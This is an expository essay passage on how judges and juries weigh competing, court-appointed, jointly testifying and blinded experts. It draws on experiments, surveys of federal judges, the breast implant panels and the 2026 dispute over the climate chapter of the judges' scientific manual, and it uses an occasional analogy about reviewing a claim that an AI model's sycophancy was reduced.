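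In the earlier example of ten trials, six successes are only about 35% as likely if the true success rate is 80% as they are if it is 60%. If the critic honestly proposes 60%, the developer proposes 80%, and λ is 1, the developer wins about 26% of the time. The average decision is then 65%, so the developer gains by exaggerating. With 60 successes in a hundred trials, the same exaggeration would win only about once in 35,000 attempts.

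Froeb and colleagues found that when both sides exaggerate as much as benefits them, decisions can be biased toward the side with the more extreme and less likely explanation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing explanations or as evidence accumulates. Competition over interpretation therefore still depends on the lay judge's ability to recognise the better explanation, and the experiments on missing control groups suggest that this ability is often weak.

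### Laboratory tests with maths problems

Most jury experiments have no agreed right verdict. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) avoided that difficulty by using maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 324 participants were adults taking undergraduate classes. They had 60 seconds on each problem to choose between two answers or leave it blank. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

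A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants to act as experts on each problem and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered incorrectly. The other expert was paid the opposite way. Each then recommended an answer. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert earned money when they answered correctly. Since lying carried no penalty, the researchers predicted that listeners would ignore both experts.

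Listeners answered more problems correctly than the control group but did not earn detectably more money, possibly because they guessed more often. A blank counts as incorrect in the accuracy measure, so guessing raises accuracy even if the monetary gains and losses cancel out.

The improvement came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where listeners were 37 percentage points more likely to be right. Listeners seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were honest, and agreement was a good sign of honesty because both experts lied on the same problem only twice. But that sign could easily disappear, since an expert who wanted listeners to be wrong had every reason to avoid agreeing with an honest expert, and might have learned to do so with more practice.

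The researchers also tried adding rules. In some groups, they fined experts for lying. In others, they checked both statements, either every time or half the time, and replaced any false statement with the correct answer before the listeners received it. In others, they let the experts give reasons and answer each other over three rounds.

| Rule added to competition | Change in the chance that an expert tells the truth, compared with competition alone | Change in the chance that a listener is right, compared with working alone |
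|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 points | +56 points |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 points | +51 points |
| Checks half the time, no fine | No detectable change | +23 points |
| Checks half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Free exchange of reasons | No detectable change | +44 points |

The $1 fine worked surprisingly well. An expert with a typical audience of eleven could gain up to $5.50 by misleading everybody, so lying could still pay. Many experts told the truth anyway, perhaps because they doubted they could fool enough people to make lying worthwhile.

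The exchange of reasons helped in a different way. The expert who wanted listeners to be wrong always lied, and the other always told the truth. Listeners improved because they could tell often enough which reasons were better.

### Who benefits, and on which problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) analysed these experiments further in *Competition in the Courtroom*, dividing listeners by their SAT maths scores. With competition alone, those in the upper half earned an estimated 19 cents per problem and those in the lower half 7 cents. People working alone earned an estimated 16 and 9 cents respectively, so hearing two opposed experts did not help the weaker group catch up with the stronger one. Boudreau and McCubbins also summarise the 2008 result more cautiously than the original abstract did, writing that competition alone tended not to help listeners overall.

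With a $15 fine for lying, the two halves earned 36 and 35 cents. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, but their figures support this less clearly. When experts could give reasons for free, the upper half earned 34 cents and the lower half 27. Both groups did much better than they would have alone, but the 7-cent gap was as wide as in the control group. It was no longer statistically significant because the estimate was less precise.

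Reasons also helped listeners less on hard problems, which the researchers defined as those that fewer than half of the control group solved. Listeners who read the experts' reasons earned 45 cents on easy problems but only 12 cents on hard ones. When the experimenters checked every statement, listeners earned 45 cents on easy problems and 38 cents on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments on hard problems were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying.

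These experiments strongly support checking experts' claims and penalising lies, but only weakly support relying on competition alone. Their conditions also favoured competition more than most real disputes do. The experimenters gave both experts the correct answer, so neither expert could be sincerely mistaken, and the experimenters could identify every lie immediately. A fine for lying will not deter an expert who believes her own bad study, and a court usually cannot look up the correct answer before imposing a fine.

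### Conditions for relying on competition

The case for letting opposing experts compete depends on these conditions:

- The parties want opposite decisions on the point in dispute, and do not share an interest in hiding the same weakness.
- Between them, they have the relevant evidence or can afford to find it.
- Both take part, and making a claim costs roughly as much as refuting it.
- They cannot forge evidence, or the chance of exposure and the penalty together make forgery a bad bet.
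- The evidence means what it appears to mean, or an opponent knows enough to explain why it doesn't.
- When the dispute is about interpretation, the lay judge can recognise the better explanation more often than chance, and there is enough evidence to make exaggeration risky.
- If only one side appears, the lay judge knows what that side could have shown and treats its silence with suspicion.

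## Appointing a neutral expert

When competition between hired experts seems unlikely to bring out the truth, a judge can appoint an expert whom neither side chose. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives American federal judges this power, but they have rarely used it. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, tried to find out why for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. They sent a questionnaire to every active federal trial judge and interviewed 68 who had appointed an expert.

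Judges usually used the rule because the parties' own experts had not given them the help they needed. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert only once, 27 described a case in which both sides had experts, who often disagreed completely. In another 13 cases, at least one side had no expert, typically because it could not afford one.

One judge had to decide whether a school for children with multiple disabilities could be built on a site that allegedly lay on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on the two sides disagreed bitterly. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but the defendants had denied access for tests that might have settled the matter. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the construction. Appointing the expert gave him evidence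 that neither side had, as well as a third opinion.

### The procedure under Rule 706

The rule sets no deadline for appointing an expert, but the judge needs time to find one and the expert needs time to work. Of the 52 appointments whose timing Cecil and Willging could classify, 31 came early, usually after the parties had exchanged their evidence. The rest came just before or during the trial, nearly always in cases tried without a jury. A judge can suspend a hearing for weeks when there are no jurors to keep waiting.

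Either side may ask for an expert, or the judge may propose one and invite objections and nominations. The judge can appoint someone the parties agree on or anyone else who is willing. In practice, 54 of 61 judges had suggested appointing an expert themselves. In 41 of 66 appointments the parties nominated nobody, and in 29 of those the judge found the expert through personal or professional contacts. A few judges appointed friends, and one took suggestions from his wife, who worked in the field. Others asked a medical school or professional association, which takes longer but can find experts the judge doesn't know. Cecil and Willging found no sign that the informal appointments had done harm, but they worried that people a judge had met while practising law might share the outlook of the judge's former clients.

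The judge must then tell the expert what to do, either in writing with a copy filed or at a conference the parties may attend. Some judges wanted the expert only to explain the technology and stay out of the dispute. Another told the expert to answer the central question in the case, whether a device infringed a patent. When one party contested an appointment, the judge had both sides propose instructions before he wrote his own. That is a good precaution because the wording can largely determine the expert's answer. For example, a neutral researcher may truthfully tell a reviewer that a method lowers sycophancy scores, but might have to say no if asked whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

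Rule 706 doesn't specify whether the judge and the expert may talk in private. More than half of the judges had done so, many of them only about practical matters such as the expert's availability. But one expert sat with the judge throughout a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks. The parties had agreed to this, and neither man told them what was said. Another judge kept a record of such conversations and disclosed their exact content. His method is better because the parties can't correct mistakes they don't know about. About half of the judges also let the expert speak to one side alone. A doctor examining an injured plaintiff has good reason for privacy, but in several other cases Cecil and Willging thought the private contact was merely convenient.

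The expert must report any findings to the parties. Each party may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness, and cross-examine the expert. Three judges asked for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading what the parties' experts had written. This gives the judge one opinion that the parties' experts have not influenced, and the judge can compare the two versions to see what changed the expert's mind.

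The judge also decides whether jurors may learn that the court appointed the expert. Jurors learned this in six of the seven jury trials identified in the interviews. In one, the side that the expert's report favoured called the expert "with great flourish" and had the order of appointment read aloud. Jurors can fairly expect to know when neither side chose a witness. But they may take the appointment as the judge's endorsement, and two judges warned jurors not to give the expert extra weight for being court-appointed.

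In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets, and the loser may have to reimburse the winner. A party can end up paying for testimony that defeats it. If one side has no money, the judge can order the other to pay everything, but most judges were reluctant to do so. Often they said they would decide on the evidence they had, so litigants without money, who most needed a neutral expert, were among the least likely to get one.

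### England's shared expert and Germany's court expert

Under the civil procedure rules that took effect in England and Wales in 1999, a court can order the parties to share one expert on an issue, known as a single joint expert. The parties usually agree on who it will be. If they cannot, the court chooses from their list or decides how the expert will be chosen. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and ask written questions about the report. The expert often does not have to answer questions in court.

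The guidance to English judges favours a joint expert where knowledge is well established and competent experts are unlikely to differ much. This saves money on questions that were unlikely to need two experts. American judges in the 1993 study mostly appointed an expert because the parties' own experts disagreed, and resolving such a disagreement is a much harder job. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that a party with more than fanciful reasons for challenging a joint report may be allowed its own expert if the stakes justify the cost.

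In German civil cases, expert evidence normally comes from an expert appointed by the court. The judge chooses the expert and sets the questions, but may ask the parties for names and must accept anyone they agree on. Many trades and professions have publicly certified experts, and the court should ordinarily prefer them. A party can object to an expert for bias on the same grounds as to a judge. It can also criticise the written report, question the expert at a hearing, and ask the court for a second report if the first is inadequate. Parties may also hire their own experts, but a hired expert's report counts as part of that party's argument.

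A German expert who wants more court work has to satisfy judges, whereas an American one has to satisfy lawyers. The German system removes the incentive to favour a client, though it may encourage opinions that are easy for a judge to use. Informal selection is also a problem in Germany. Cecil and Willging cite the legal scholar John Langbein's observation that German judges, too, find experts through recommendations.

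### Why American judges seldom appoint one

The questionnaire went out in January 1988. Of the 431 judges who replied, 86 (one in five) had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. Together they had made about 225 appointments. Just over half of the 86 had made only one, and four had made ten or more. Still, 87% of the judges who answered the question thought that such experts could help in at least some cases.

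Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty paying the expert | 14 |
| The need becomes clear too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

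The practical obstacles rank well below the first two reasons. Most of these judges trusted the parties to produce the evidence and saw appointing an expert as a remedy for the occasional case where they failed to. Clearer rules on payment would help slightly but would not change that attitude. Gross concluded that the reform had failed repeatedly in formal litigation, although neutral experts worked reasonably well in some administrative settings. He therefore closely examined two proposals that would make appointment compulsory.

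The survey predates *Daubert*, which gave judges a new reason to want scientific advice. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* (Lambert and Oytana, 2019) starts from the observation that courts are appointing neutral experts more and more often, but it doesn't report a new count of American judges. The one-in-five figure is therefore best read as describing the late 1980s.

### How often courts agreed with the expert

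Cecil and Willging asked the judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue consistently with the expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes. Two said no, and in both of those cases a judge without a jury had decided on legal grounds separate from the technical question. Another two said that the expert had explained the technical issues without giving advice, and the remaining three had combined the expert's information with other evidence to shape the outcome.

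Agreement doesn't prove influence, because the court might have reached the same result anyway. Three of the 51 cases offer better evidence, because the appointed expert confirmed a hired expert's testimony that the judge had doubted. But 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the appointed expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one. The jury cases are more striking. In one, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who blamed their illnesses on their working conditions. The jury followed the doctor's finding on every worker, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. In a series of 16 asbestos cases, juries agreed with the court's expert in 13.

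None of this tells us whether the experts were right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the expert is right with probability q, and the court follows the expert in 51 cases out of 53, or 96%, whether or not the expert is right. Then

court's accuracy = 0.96q + 0.04(1 − q)

If the expert is right 90% of the time, the court is right 87% of the time, but if the expert is right 60% of the time, the court's accuracy falls to 59%. A survey of agreement would give 96% in both cases. A judge who would have been right 70% of the time without help gains from the appointment only if the expert is right more than about 72% of the time. She may also have given up a decision the law expects her to make herself.

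Cross-examination, which might have exposed the experts' mistakes, seems to have been gentle. Twenty judges described cases in which the expert testified, and 15 of them said explicitly that a party had cross-examined the expert. None suggested that the questions had troubled the expert. Perhaps the experts were so sound that there was little to attack, or lawyers saw no point in attacking someone the judge had chosen.

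### The breast implant cases

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted the use of silicone gel breast implants because manufacturers had not shown that the implants were safe. Thousands of women sued. Many claimed that silicone had given them lupus, scleroderma or another connective tissue disease, or had damaged their immune systems in ways that fitted no standard diagnosis.

In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare* (1996), Judge Robert Jones of the federal court in Oregon had to decide whether the women's experts could testify about these diseases. He used the court's general powers, not Rule 706, to appoint four technical advisers, who would help him understand the science but not testify before a jury. They covered epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and toxicology, and polymer chemistry. A scientist uninvolved in the litigation helped him screen candidates.

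The advisers sat with Jones for four days in August 1996, heard experts from both sides testify, and questioned them. They then wrote reports, which the lawyers could question them about. In December, Jones excluded the women's expert testimony that implants caused systemic disease. He wanted epidemiological evidence that implants more than doubled the risk, which is when (R − 1)/R exceeds one half, and the women's experts did not have it. But he postponed the effect of his ruling until a larger panel had reported.

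Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was managing the pretrial stages of federal implant cases from across the country, had ordered that panel under Rule 706 in May 1996. A selection committee looked for candidates, the parties could object to them, and in October Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reviewed the published research, heard the parties' experts, and wrote a chapter each. Their report came out at the end of 1998, more than two years after their appointment. The federal judiciary paid the cost of about $1 million, which avoided the usual quarrel over fees.

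The panel found no good evidence that the implants caused connective tissue disease or the immune disorders the women alleged. Its members testified on video so that courts around the country could use their testimony without calling them repeatedly. Judges elsewhere relied on the report when they excluded testimony that the implants caused these diseases. The report's effect is hard to judge because several large studies had already pointed the same way and manufacturers had settled or agreed terms for many of the claims.

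There is better evidence that the panel was right than that the experts in the 1993 study were. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the research separately and reached the same conclusion. But the two groups read many of the same studies, so a flaw in those studies could have misled both.

Lawyers for the women objected that the panel's rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell, had financial dealings while serving on the panel with a company they were suing, but Pointer kept him on. The panel's conclusions were also limited to the questions Pointer had asked, which concerned connective tissue and immune disorders. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which was outside those questions. Someone who remembered only that neutral scientists had cleared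 the implants would have overestimated what the panel had found.

### What mock jurors do with a neutral expert

Experiments can vary the expert's status while keeping the rest of the trial the same. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a video of a re-enacted rape trial. Afterward, 540 deliberated as jurors, and the other 146 were alternates who did not deliberate. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions to rape, or a polygraph test. The researchers also varied whether the expert was adversarial or court-appointed, and whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced. A control group saw no expert.

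The jurors gave neutral testimony no more weight than adversarial testimony, and the court's involvement did not lower their opinion of the judge or of the trial's fairness. More worryingly, deliberating jurors responded less to the content of neutral testimony, perhaps because they felt less need to scrutinise an expert whom neither side had hired.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, got a different result. Mock jurors heard a case about a car accident injury, with a medical expert testifying for each side. In some versions, a court-appointed expert also testified and agreed with one side's expert. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert supported a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall interpret this as reliance on a simple cue, much like the reliance on credentials that Joel Cooper had found in the PCB experiment.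 The exception suggests that other attitudes, perhaps a dislike of corporations, can outweigh the cue.

Jurors may have responded to the number of experts on each side rather than to the court expert's neutrality. When the court's expert agreed with one of the hired experts, two doctors opposed one, so a juror who only counted experts would also have sided with the majority. Another version of the study, in which one party called two experts, would help separate these explanations.

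The conflict with the judges' reports arises partly because the studies measured different things. Brekke and colleagues tested whether neutral status added weight to testimony, whereas the judges reported how often the result matched the expert's view. An expert who is persuasive for other reasons can produce high agreement even if neutral status adds nothing. The judges had also appointed experts where the evidence was missing or deadlocked, so almost any competent witness might have determined the result. Cooper and Hall's jurors were in a more similar situation, which may be why that study's results look more like the judges' reports.

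Most of the appointments in the 1993 study also concerned trials without a jury. In those trials, the judge had picked the expert, perhaps through a friend, and was describing her own decision, so she may well have trusted the expert more than a juror would. The few jury trials are closer to the experiments, but the judge had to infer what had persuaded the jury. I think the experiment by Brekke and colleagues is better evidence of whether a neutral label persuades by itself, while the judges' reports are better evidence of how much a neutral expert matters in cases where judges want one.

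### Whose neutrality, and who finds the error

One judge told Cecil and Willging, "In most fields, there is no neutral." An expert with no connection to either party can still belong to a school of thought that determines their answer. Cecil and Willging define a neutral expert as someone who answers in line with generally accepted knowledge, whatever the parties' interests. This definition works well if the field agrees and is right. But a court-appointed forensic dentist might have vouched for bite-mark comparison as sincerely as a hired one, because the mistake was in what forensic dentists generally accepted.

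Suppose 70% of a field belongs to one school and 30% to another. A judge who picks one expert at random has a 30% chance of choosing someone from the smaller school, and she may not be able to tell from the report that she has. If she picks three, she has a 63% chance of hearing from both schools, but the smaller school will still hold the majority on about 22% of panels. Two experts hired by opposing sides would almost always show her that both schools exist, but not that one is more than twice as large as the other. She could learn both facts by asking a neutral expert to describe the range of views in the field before giving an opinion, provided the expert describes the rival school fairly.

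Larger panels don't help when the whole field makes the same mistake. If researchers who study sycophancy all rely on the same flawed benchmark, three neutral experts from that field may all approve a method that doesn't work. The reviewer would do better to add someone from outside the field, or to order a new test, as the judge in the school case did.

The other half of the objection is that nobody may look for the neutral expert's mistakes. Lambert and Oytana model a judge and an expert who each choose how hard to work. The expert works less when the judge works more, so the judge has a reason to leave the work to the expert. In the model, the judge generally does less than would be best for society and may also appoint experts too often. Lambert and Oytana suggest tying the use of experts to the complexity of the case. The result comes from assumptions about motives, not from observing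 courts, but it fits a real temptation to stop inquiring once an expert has been appointed.

Rule 706 addresses this by letting the parties still call their own experts, and the side that the report hurts has every reason to attack it. This works only if that side can pay and the judge is willing to listen. Jones's procedure in *Hall* made better use of the opposing experts, because his advisers questioned them before forming a view and then had to defend their own reports. E. Donald Elliott, a law professor whose proposal Cecil and Willging describe, would have the neutral expert say only whether scientists in the field would seriously doubt the hired experts' methods, not who should win. The parties would still argue the case through their own experts, but the proposal does not help if the field's accepted methods are flawed.

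Even if this objection holds, neutral experts' mistakes are less likely to favour whoever is paying. A study at John Jay College found less bias in appointed experts than in hired ones. If a judge must rely on an unexamined opinion, it is better that no party chose it from among ten.

### The dispute over the judges' climate chapter

Courts can also get neutral advice from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide to scientific methods for American judges first published in 1994. According to Dechert's *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts* (2026), the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released the fourth edition on 31 December 2025, with new chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science.

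The climate chapter stayed in the judiciary's version of the manual for five weeks. Wentz and Horton, who wrote the chapter, recount in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* (2026) that 27 state attorneys general demanded its withdrawal on 29 January, and that 22 of them then urged Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut off its funding. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that the center's director announced the chapter's omission in a one-sentence letter on 6 February. Twenty-eight of the manual's co-authors protested in an open letter, quoted in Earth.Org's *'Political Attack'*, that judges had lost a baseline for assessing "adversarially hired and paid witnesses".

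The critics' strongest complaint concerned Michael Burger, who directs the Columbia University centre where Wentz and Horton work. He is also counsel to a law firm that represents many of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. In March, Roger Pielke Jr. argued in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* that Burger was an unacknowledged author. By Pielke's count, the chapter's sections on linking extreme weather to climate change took more than 40% of their text from a 2020 article that Burger had led. Wentz and Horton co-wrote that article, and the chapter cited it in a footnote.

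House Judiciary Committee staff later released emails that made the complaint more serious. According to Pielke's *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, the National Academies had invited Burger to write the chapter, and the Federal Judicial Center had him removed as an author because of the possible conflict of interest. He agreed, but kept taking part in the drafting and editing "behind the scenes". Pielke is a determined critic of the chapter, and this is one side's reading of the emails. If he describes them accurately, the center recognised the conflict but failed to keep Burger out of the drafting.

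Defenders of the manual cite its extensive peer review, but reviewers cannot allow for a contributor's interests if they do not know that person contributed. National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026), an opinion piece by a forensic accountant who testifies in court, adds that one of the chapter's reviewers had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in climate cases. It also says the chapter presents contested methods as settled. That second claim has to be checked against the scientific evidence. Burger's involvement is a good reason to check the chapter, but it does not show that any sentence in it is false.

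The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their website. On 7 August, after President Trump had threatened the academies' funding, the National Academy of Sciences took it down and announced an independent review, as Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The academy said the review would examine how it had produced the chapter, not whether climate science was valid, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*. Three weeks later, the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026) dismissed the review in advance as a likely whitewash. Critics who distrust the academy will probably distrust its review of itself, and its defenders can say it acted under threat.

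It took opponents with a political motive to bring the emails to light, which counts in favour of letting interested parties investigate a neutral source. The same opponents had demanded the chapter's removal before the emails were public, so the fact that they got it removed is little evidence of whether it was accurate. A judge with a climate case can still appoint an expert under Rule 706. She should ask for a list of everyone who helps write the report and who their clients are, and let both sides question its conclusions.

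## Joint hearings, blinded experts and other mixed arrangements

Courts can also let the parties hire their own experts but change how those experts work. Judges in Australia and England sometimes have opposing experts write a joint statement, testify side by side and question each other. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". Under a separate proposal, the parties would still hire the experts, but the experts wouldn't know which party had hired them.

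### How a joint hearing works

The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016) is the fullest account of the English practice. It traces the idea to Australia's Competition Tribunal, from which the Supreme Court of New South Wales adopted it. The court's judges found many experts partisan, and months could pass between one side's expert testifying and the other's.

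In England, each expert writes a separate report, and the two sides exchange them. The experts then meet, normally without the lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on, with reasons for each disagreement. Their discussion cannot be mentioned at trial unless the parties agree, so an expert can concede a weak point without a lawyer quoting the conversation in court. Butt's *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States* describes a similar meeting and joint report in Australia.

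The disagreements become the agenda for the hearing. In the sycophancy dispute, the developer's expert and the critic's expert might agree that the benchmark scores rose and that every user in the benchmark was mistaken. The reviewer would then need to hear arguments only about whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

At the trial, the experts take the oath together. The judge goes through the agenda one item at a time, asking each expert for a view and inviting the other to comment or ask questions. The lawyers can then ask their own questions, although under the English rules a full cross-examination is generally unnecessary. Finally, the judge may summarise each expert's position and ask the expert to confirm or correct it. This gives a non-expert judge who has misunderstood the evidence a chance to find out before deciding.

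In *Streetmap v Google* (2016), a competition case about online maps, the judge let two opposing economists question each other and thought this cut their evidence from two days to one. The economists largely came to agree on the basic economics but remained far apart on how to interpret some of the data.

Some English courts use a milder version in which the lawyers still control the questioning and the experts testify one after the other on each issue. Colorado's water courts put more emphasis on the stage before trial, when they order opposing scientific experts to collaborate. *Adversarial Collaboration* (2023) asks whether an expert who has sought consensus at that stage will become partisan again on the witness stand.

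### What judges, lawyers and experts reported

England tested joint hearings in Manchester from 2010, in cases where both sides consented. Solicitors Journal reports that only three of the pilot cases had gone to trial when Genn published interim findings in *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot* (2012), and it describes the participants' responses as mixed. Genn wrote in *Experts* that the main benefits were efficiency and the ease with which experts could give evidence and the court could examine their differences. Three trials can't show how the procedure would work elsewhere, especially since parties who volunteer for a joint hearing may be more cooperative than most.

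In 2013 the procedure became part of the English rules, and judges no longer needed the parties' consent to use it. Three years later, the Civil Justice Council surveyed people who had used it or were interested in it, and received replies from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts.

| Did the joint hearing... | Judges saying yes | Lawyers saying yes | Experts saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| save hearing time? | 100% | 56% | 73% |
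| improve the quality of the evidence? | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| help the court decide disputed issues? | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| save the parties money? | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' percentages come from very few people. Figures of 83% and 33% fit six or twelve judges answering those questions, but not fourteen.

Shorter hearings didn't necessarily save money because the lawyers still had to prepare a cross-examination in case they needed one. Between 23% and 33% of each group said lawyers had conducted a full cross-examination after the judge's questions. Judges also had to prepare more thoroughly to lead the discussion, which moved some of the cost from the parties to the public.

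Experts were the least enthusiastic about the quality of the evidence, and they split almost evenly on whether joint hearings made testimony more neutral (44% said yes and 42% no). About a third learned only on the day of the hearing that they would be testifying jointly. One described the discussion as "who dominates wins". Another, who knew the opposing expert, said that he had become more vocal and the other less so. A lay judge could easily mistake the more vocal expert for the one with the better argument.

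None of these figures measures accuracy. The survey asked participants what they thought of the hearings, and nobody compared the decisions with a known right answer. Judges who say that joint testimony helped them decide may have understood the dispute better, or they may have felt more comfortable choosing. *Judging Surveys*, a Cambridge University Press article put online in 2025, criticises reformers of expert evidence in Australia for relying mainly on judges' views. England still changed its rules after the review, and according to Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, the changes aimed to "steer" courts towards hearings led by the judge.

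An agreement between experts can also be wrong, or less complete than it looks. The Civil Justice Council warned that some apparent agreements in joint statements disappear under cross-examination. If the judge takes an agreed point off the agenda, it may never be examined again.

### Whether joint testimony makes experts less partisan

Psychologists at John Jay College in New York used $260,000 from the US National Science Foundation to run three studies of joint testimony. Grantome, a database of research grants, reproduces their report on all three.

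In the study of experts, clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a man was criminally responsible for his part in a simulated bank robbery. The researchers first classified the participants by whether they already favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to act as ordinary hired experts, hired experts who would testify jointly, or court-appointed experts. The participants reviewed the evidence, wrote reports and testified in a mock courtroom. Those in the joint group also wrote a joint report.

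Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) found that prosecution experts rated the defendant much more responsible than defence experts did (d = 1.87). If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen defence expert about 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the largest effect Murrie and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from grouping the experts by prior attitude, which resembles selection by a lawyer and would add to any drift after hiring.

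Joint testimony did not remove this gap, and the gap did not shrink between the experts' reading the evidence and testifying. The average ratings of joint and ordinary experts were almost identical (d = 0.04), but that is little evidence about allegiance. If joint testimony had lowered the ratings of the prosecution's experts and raised those of the defence's experts by the same amount, the average would not have changed.

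The study was too small to rule out a useful reduction in the gap. Only 48 of the 93 people who reviewed the evidence testified. If they were spread evenly over the three roles and two sides, each group had eight members. The margin of error for how much joint testimony narrowed the gap would then be roughly 1.4 standard deviations, so joint testimony could have halved the gap without the researchers detecting it.

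The project report says that court-appointed experts were less biased than either group of hired experts, because their existing leanings did not affect their ratings. This suggests that leanings matter more when an expert works for one side. But the abstract of the published article doesn't mention the result, and the court-appointed group was small, so the lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence that there was none.

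In another of the studies, lawyers read the CVs of six experts who differed in expertise and bias. They rated the most biased experts as the most desirable, yet 56% chose to hire someone with high credibility and low bias. Telling them that the experts would testify jointly made no difference to whom they hired, although supporters of joint hearings had hoped that lawyers would look for more moderate experts.

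### Whether jurors judge joint testimony better

The result for jurors is more encouraging. Members of the public, acting as jurors, watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant claimed to be insane. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence for this claim, the difficulty of the language, which expert had better credentials, and whether the experts testified jointly. Jurors who saw the experts testify in the usual way tended to side with the one who had better credentials, however strong or weak the evidence was. Joint testimony removed the effect of credentials, and jurors still responded to the strength of the evidence.

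A plausible explanation is that jurors who hear two answers to the same question can compare the answers and have less need to compare the experts. If so, a joint hearing would make jurors rely less on credentials, as Cooper and colleagues found they did when testimony was technical. But the project report gives no sample size or effect sizes for the jurors, and the lead researcher, Kovera (2024), lists a journal article for the study of experts but none for the study of jurors.

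*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) tested joint testimony on 150 people called for jury service, also in an insanity case. Joint testimony did not improve their understanding of the evidence or change their verdicts, though it made experts who favoured the defence seem more credible. Jurors' existing attitudes towards the insanity defence mattered more than how the experts testified. The two experiments are compatible, since joint testimony could stop jurors from relying on experts' credentials without helping them understand psychiatry.

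Neither experiment reflects how courts normally use the procedure. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) notes that Australian courts often use joint testimony, but not in jury trials. Judges there have read the reports and the joint statement before the experts speak.

### Hiding the client from the expert

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed a different remedy in 2010. A litigant who wants an opinion asks an intermediary, such as a scientific association, to pick a qualified expert at random from its list. The intermediary pays the expert and passes on all messages, so the expert writes the opinion without knowing which side asked for it. The litigant can use a favorable opinion in court and doesn't have to disclose an unfavorable one. If the litigant decides to use the opinion, the expert learns who the client is before giving a deposition.

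Random selection keeps a litigant from choosing a sympathetic expert, but she can achieve much the same effect by discarding unwelcome opinions. Suppose a randomly chosen expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and experts err independently. A single blinded opinion in favour of a claim is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A litigant who can ask five experts and show the court only a favourable opinion will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but she also has a 67% chance of finding one if it is false. Her expert's support is then only about 1.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. The intermediary could prevent this by telling the court how many opinions she had requested.

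Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested whether blinding makes an expert more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side, at most one of whom was blinded. When neither was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. Blinding an expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert. Starting from 46%, that would raise the share finding negligence to about 63% if the patient's expert was blinded, or lower it to about 30% if the doctor's was. Blinding also moved the average award by more than $100,000 in favor of the side with the blinded expert.

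This gives litigants a good reason to use blinded experts even if no court requires it, but it doesn't show that jurors decide better. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, so when the doctor's expert was blinded, jurors became more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Jurors' extra trust in blinded experts is reasonable only if blinded opinions are more often right.

Evidence on that point is harder to find. Robertson and Yokum cite a study of asbestos cases in which radiologists working for plaintiffs found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for independent reviewers. But defence lawyers commissioned the review, so the difference doesn't establish which group was more accurate.

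### A test with a known answer

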